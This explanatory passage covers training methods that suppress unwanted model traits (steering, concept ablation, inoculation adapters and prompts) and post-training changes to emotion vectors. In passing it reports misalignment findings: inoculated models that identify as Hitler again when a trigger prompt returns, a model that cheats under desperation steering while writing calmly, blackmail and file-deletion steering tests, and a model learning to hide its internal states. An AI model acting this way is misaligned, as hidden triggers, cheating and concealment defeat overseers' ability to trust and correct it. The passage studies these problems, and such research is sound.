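Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had reduced refusal and that the steering partly prevented this. They report that MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so capability scores wouldn't have revealed the change in refusal. Steering against sycophancy affected safety less, improving it on some benchmarks and worsening it on others.

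The researchers tested only harmful requests, so the models may have refused more often because they recognised harm better or because they had become more likely to refuse any request. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The choice of vector also matters during training. If the support developer's vector mixes the customer's anger with the assistant's grovelling, adding it during training makes the model represent every customer as angrier. Training might then adjust the weights to discount anger, and the deployed assistant could underreact to furious customers.

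### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. As Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inoculation Adapters*, the method projects the activations away from a set of directions representing the concept, both when computing the model's output and when computing the weight updates, so training can't rely on those directions. The developer stops the ablation after training, so the deployed model can use them again.

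Ablating the anger direction during training would make it harder for the support assistant to learn to grovel to angry customers, but also harder to learn to calm them or call a human. If the grovelling direction were ablated instead, the assistant could still use the anger direction to learn those better responses, as long as the two directions don't overlap much.

Riché and colleagues propose another method, the inoculation adapter. They first train a small set of extra weights to produce only the unwanted trait. They freeze this set and keep it attached while a second set learns the task, then discard the first set before deployment. This is the same idea as preventative steering, except that the trait comes from weights whose effect can vary with the input instead of from a fixed vector.

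They compared the methods in nine experiments, each with training data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but retained less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. A version that learned when to apply the adapter retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on this trade-off, but the confidence intervals were wide.

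The wanted traits included speaking French, adding academic references and selling products. None of these requires recognising the trigger for the unwanted trait, so testing for them is like testing general ability in steering experiments. A closer test for the support assistant would be whether it still calls a human when a customer is angry, as wanted, after training has removed the unwanted trait of grovelling to angry customers.

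### Responses that come back

Training can also make a response disappear in ordinary use while tying it to a new trigger. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes that instruction afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used such a prompt on models whose training data would otherwise lead them to identify as Hitler. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler. With the training prompt restored, the rate was 90%, and close paraphrases of the prompt also brought the behaviour back.

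The new trigger can be broad. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, prompts that contradicted the original instruction or shared its keywords could also restore the behaviour. For example, a support assistant trained under the instruction "You grovel to customers" might start grovelling when told "Do not grovel". The basic inoculation adapter created fewer and weaker triggers of this kind, while the version that retained the most of the wanted trait created more.

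*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly also produced activations closest to those from the inoculated training context. Similarity in activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that developers could check for prompts that produce activations like those from training, even when their wording is quite different.

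### What post-training did to emotion vectors

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, also changes how strongly emotion vectors activate. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after this training on neutral and emotionally charged questions. They measured the activation of the same emotion vectors in both versions, at the colon just before the reply.

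The pattern of activations across emotions stayed largely the same, with a correlation between the two versions of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. The changes were also very similar for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger for the charged ones. Brooding, reflective and gloomy vectors became more active, while playful, enthusiastic and spiteful ones became less so.

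One prompt came from a user who had stopped talking to most people and wanted the assistant's approval. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active both before and after training. After training, "weary" and "gloomy" rose, "elated" fell, and the reply expressed concern more directly. The model became less flattering but kept the activation associated with sympathy, which is close to what the support developer wants.

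A uniform shift keeps emotionally charged and neutral prompts apart, which suggests that recognition survives. But readings at the colon mostly reflect the coming reply, and the shifts were larger in later layers, where the researchers expect the planned reply to matter more. The correlations are therefore better evidence about the response than about whether the model still recognised the user's emotion. Reading the other-speaker vectors in both versions would test recognition more directly.

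### Two warnings about training emotions away

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all representations of negative emotion might leave a model unable to recognise or respond properly to situations that deserve concern. Two of their examples from training tasks make this plausible, because a negative emotion vector was active when the model found a real problem. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused to design features that would exploit children, and the "panicked" vector was active when it counted 21 customers in a document that listed 20.

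These examples don't show that the model needed the vectors to detect the problems. The steering experiments on blackmail and file deletion provide some causal evidence, but steering may have changed how much weight the models gave the danger rather than whether they recognised it.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) provides evidence against the broad form of this warning. It used DPO, training only on numerical puzzles, to make a Gemma model less frustrated. The training cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% without lowering scores on EmoBench, a test of understanding and applying emotions. But it targeted the model's own frustration, which is much narrower than suppressing every negative emotion. EmoBench also doesn't test whether the model recognizes when the user it is talking to is upset.

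As one alternative, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest shaping emotions earlier, by adding more examples of healthy responses to adversity to the pretraining data. The toxicity results are a reason to add these examples without deleting the unhealthy ones. By reading many composed replies to furious people, a model sees both the anger and a better response to it. If it read only calm conversations, it might have trouble recognising the anger.

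They also warn that penalising displays of emotion might teach a model to hide its internal states instead of changing them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy. Claude's emotion deflection vectors, and its composed writing when desperation steering made it cheat, show that a model's internal states can differ from what it expresses. Neither result shows that training against emotional displays causes such a difference.

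*Gemma Needs Help* reports that training reduced Gemma's internal emotion activations along with its outward expression of emotion, even when the researchers measured the activations on highly frustrated replies. This suggests that training reduced the emotion rather than concealing it, but probes for ordinary emotions could miss a deflected one. Measuring the vectors for both ordinary and deflected emotions before and after training would show whether the emotion had faded or the model had learned to mask it.
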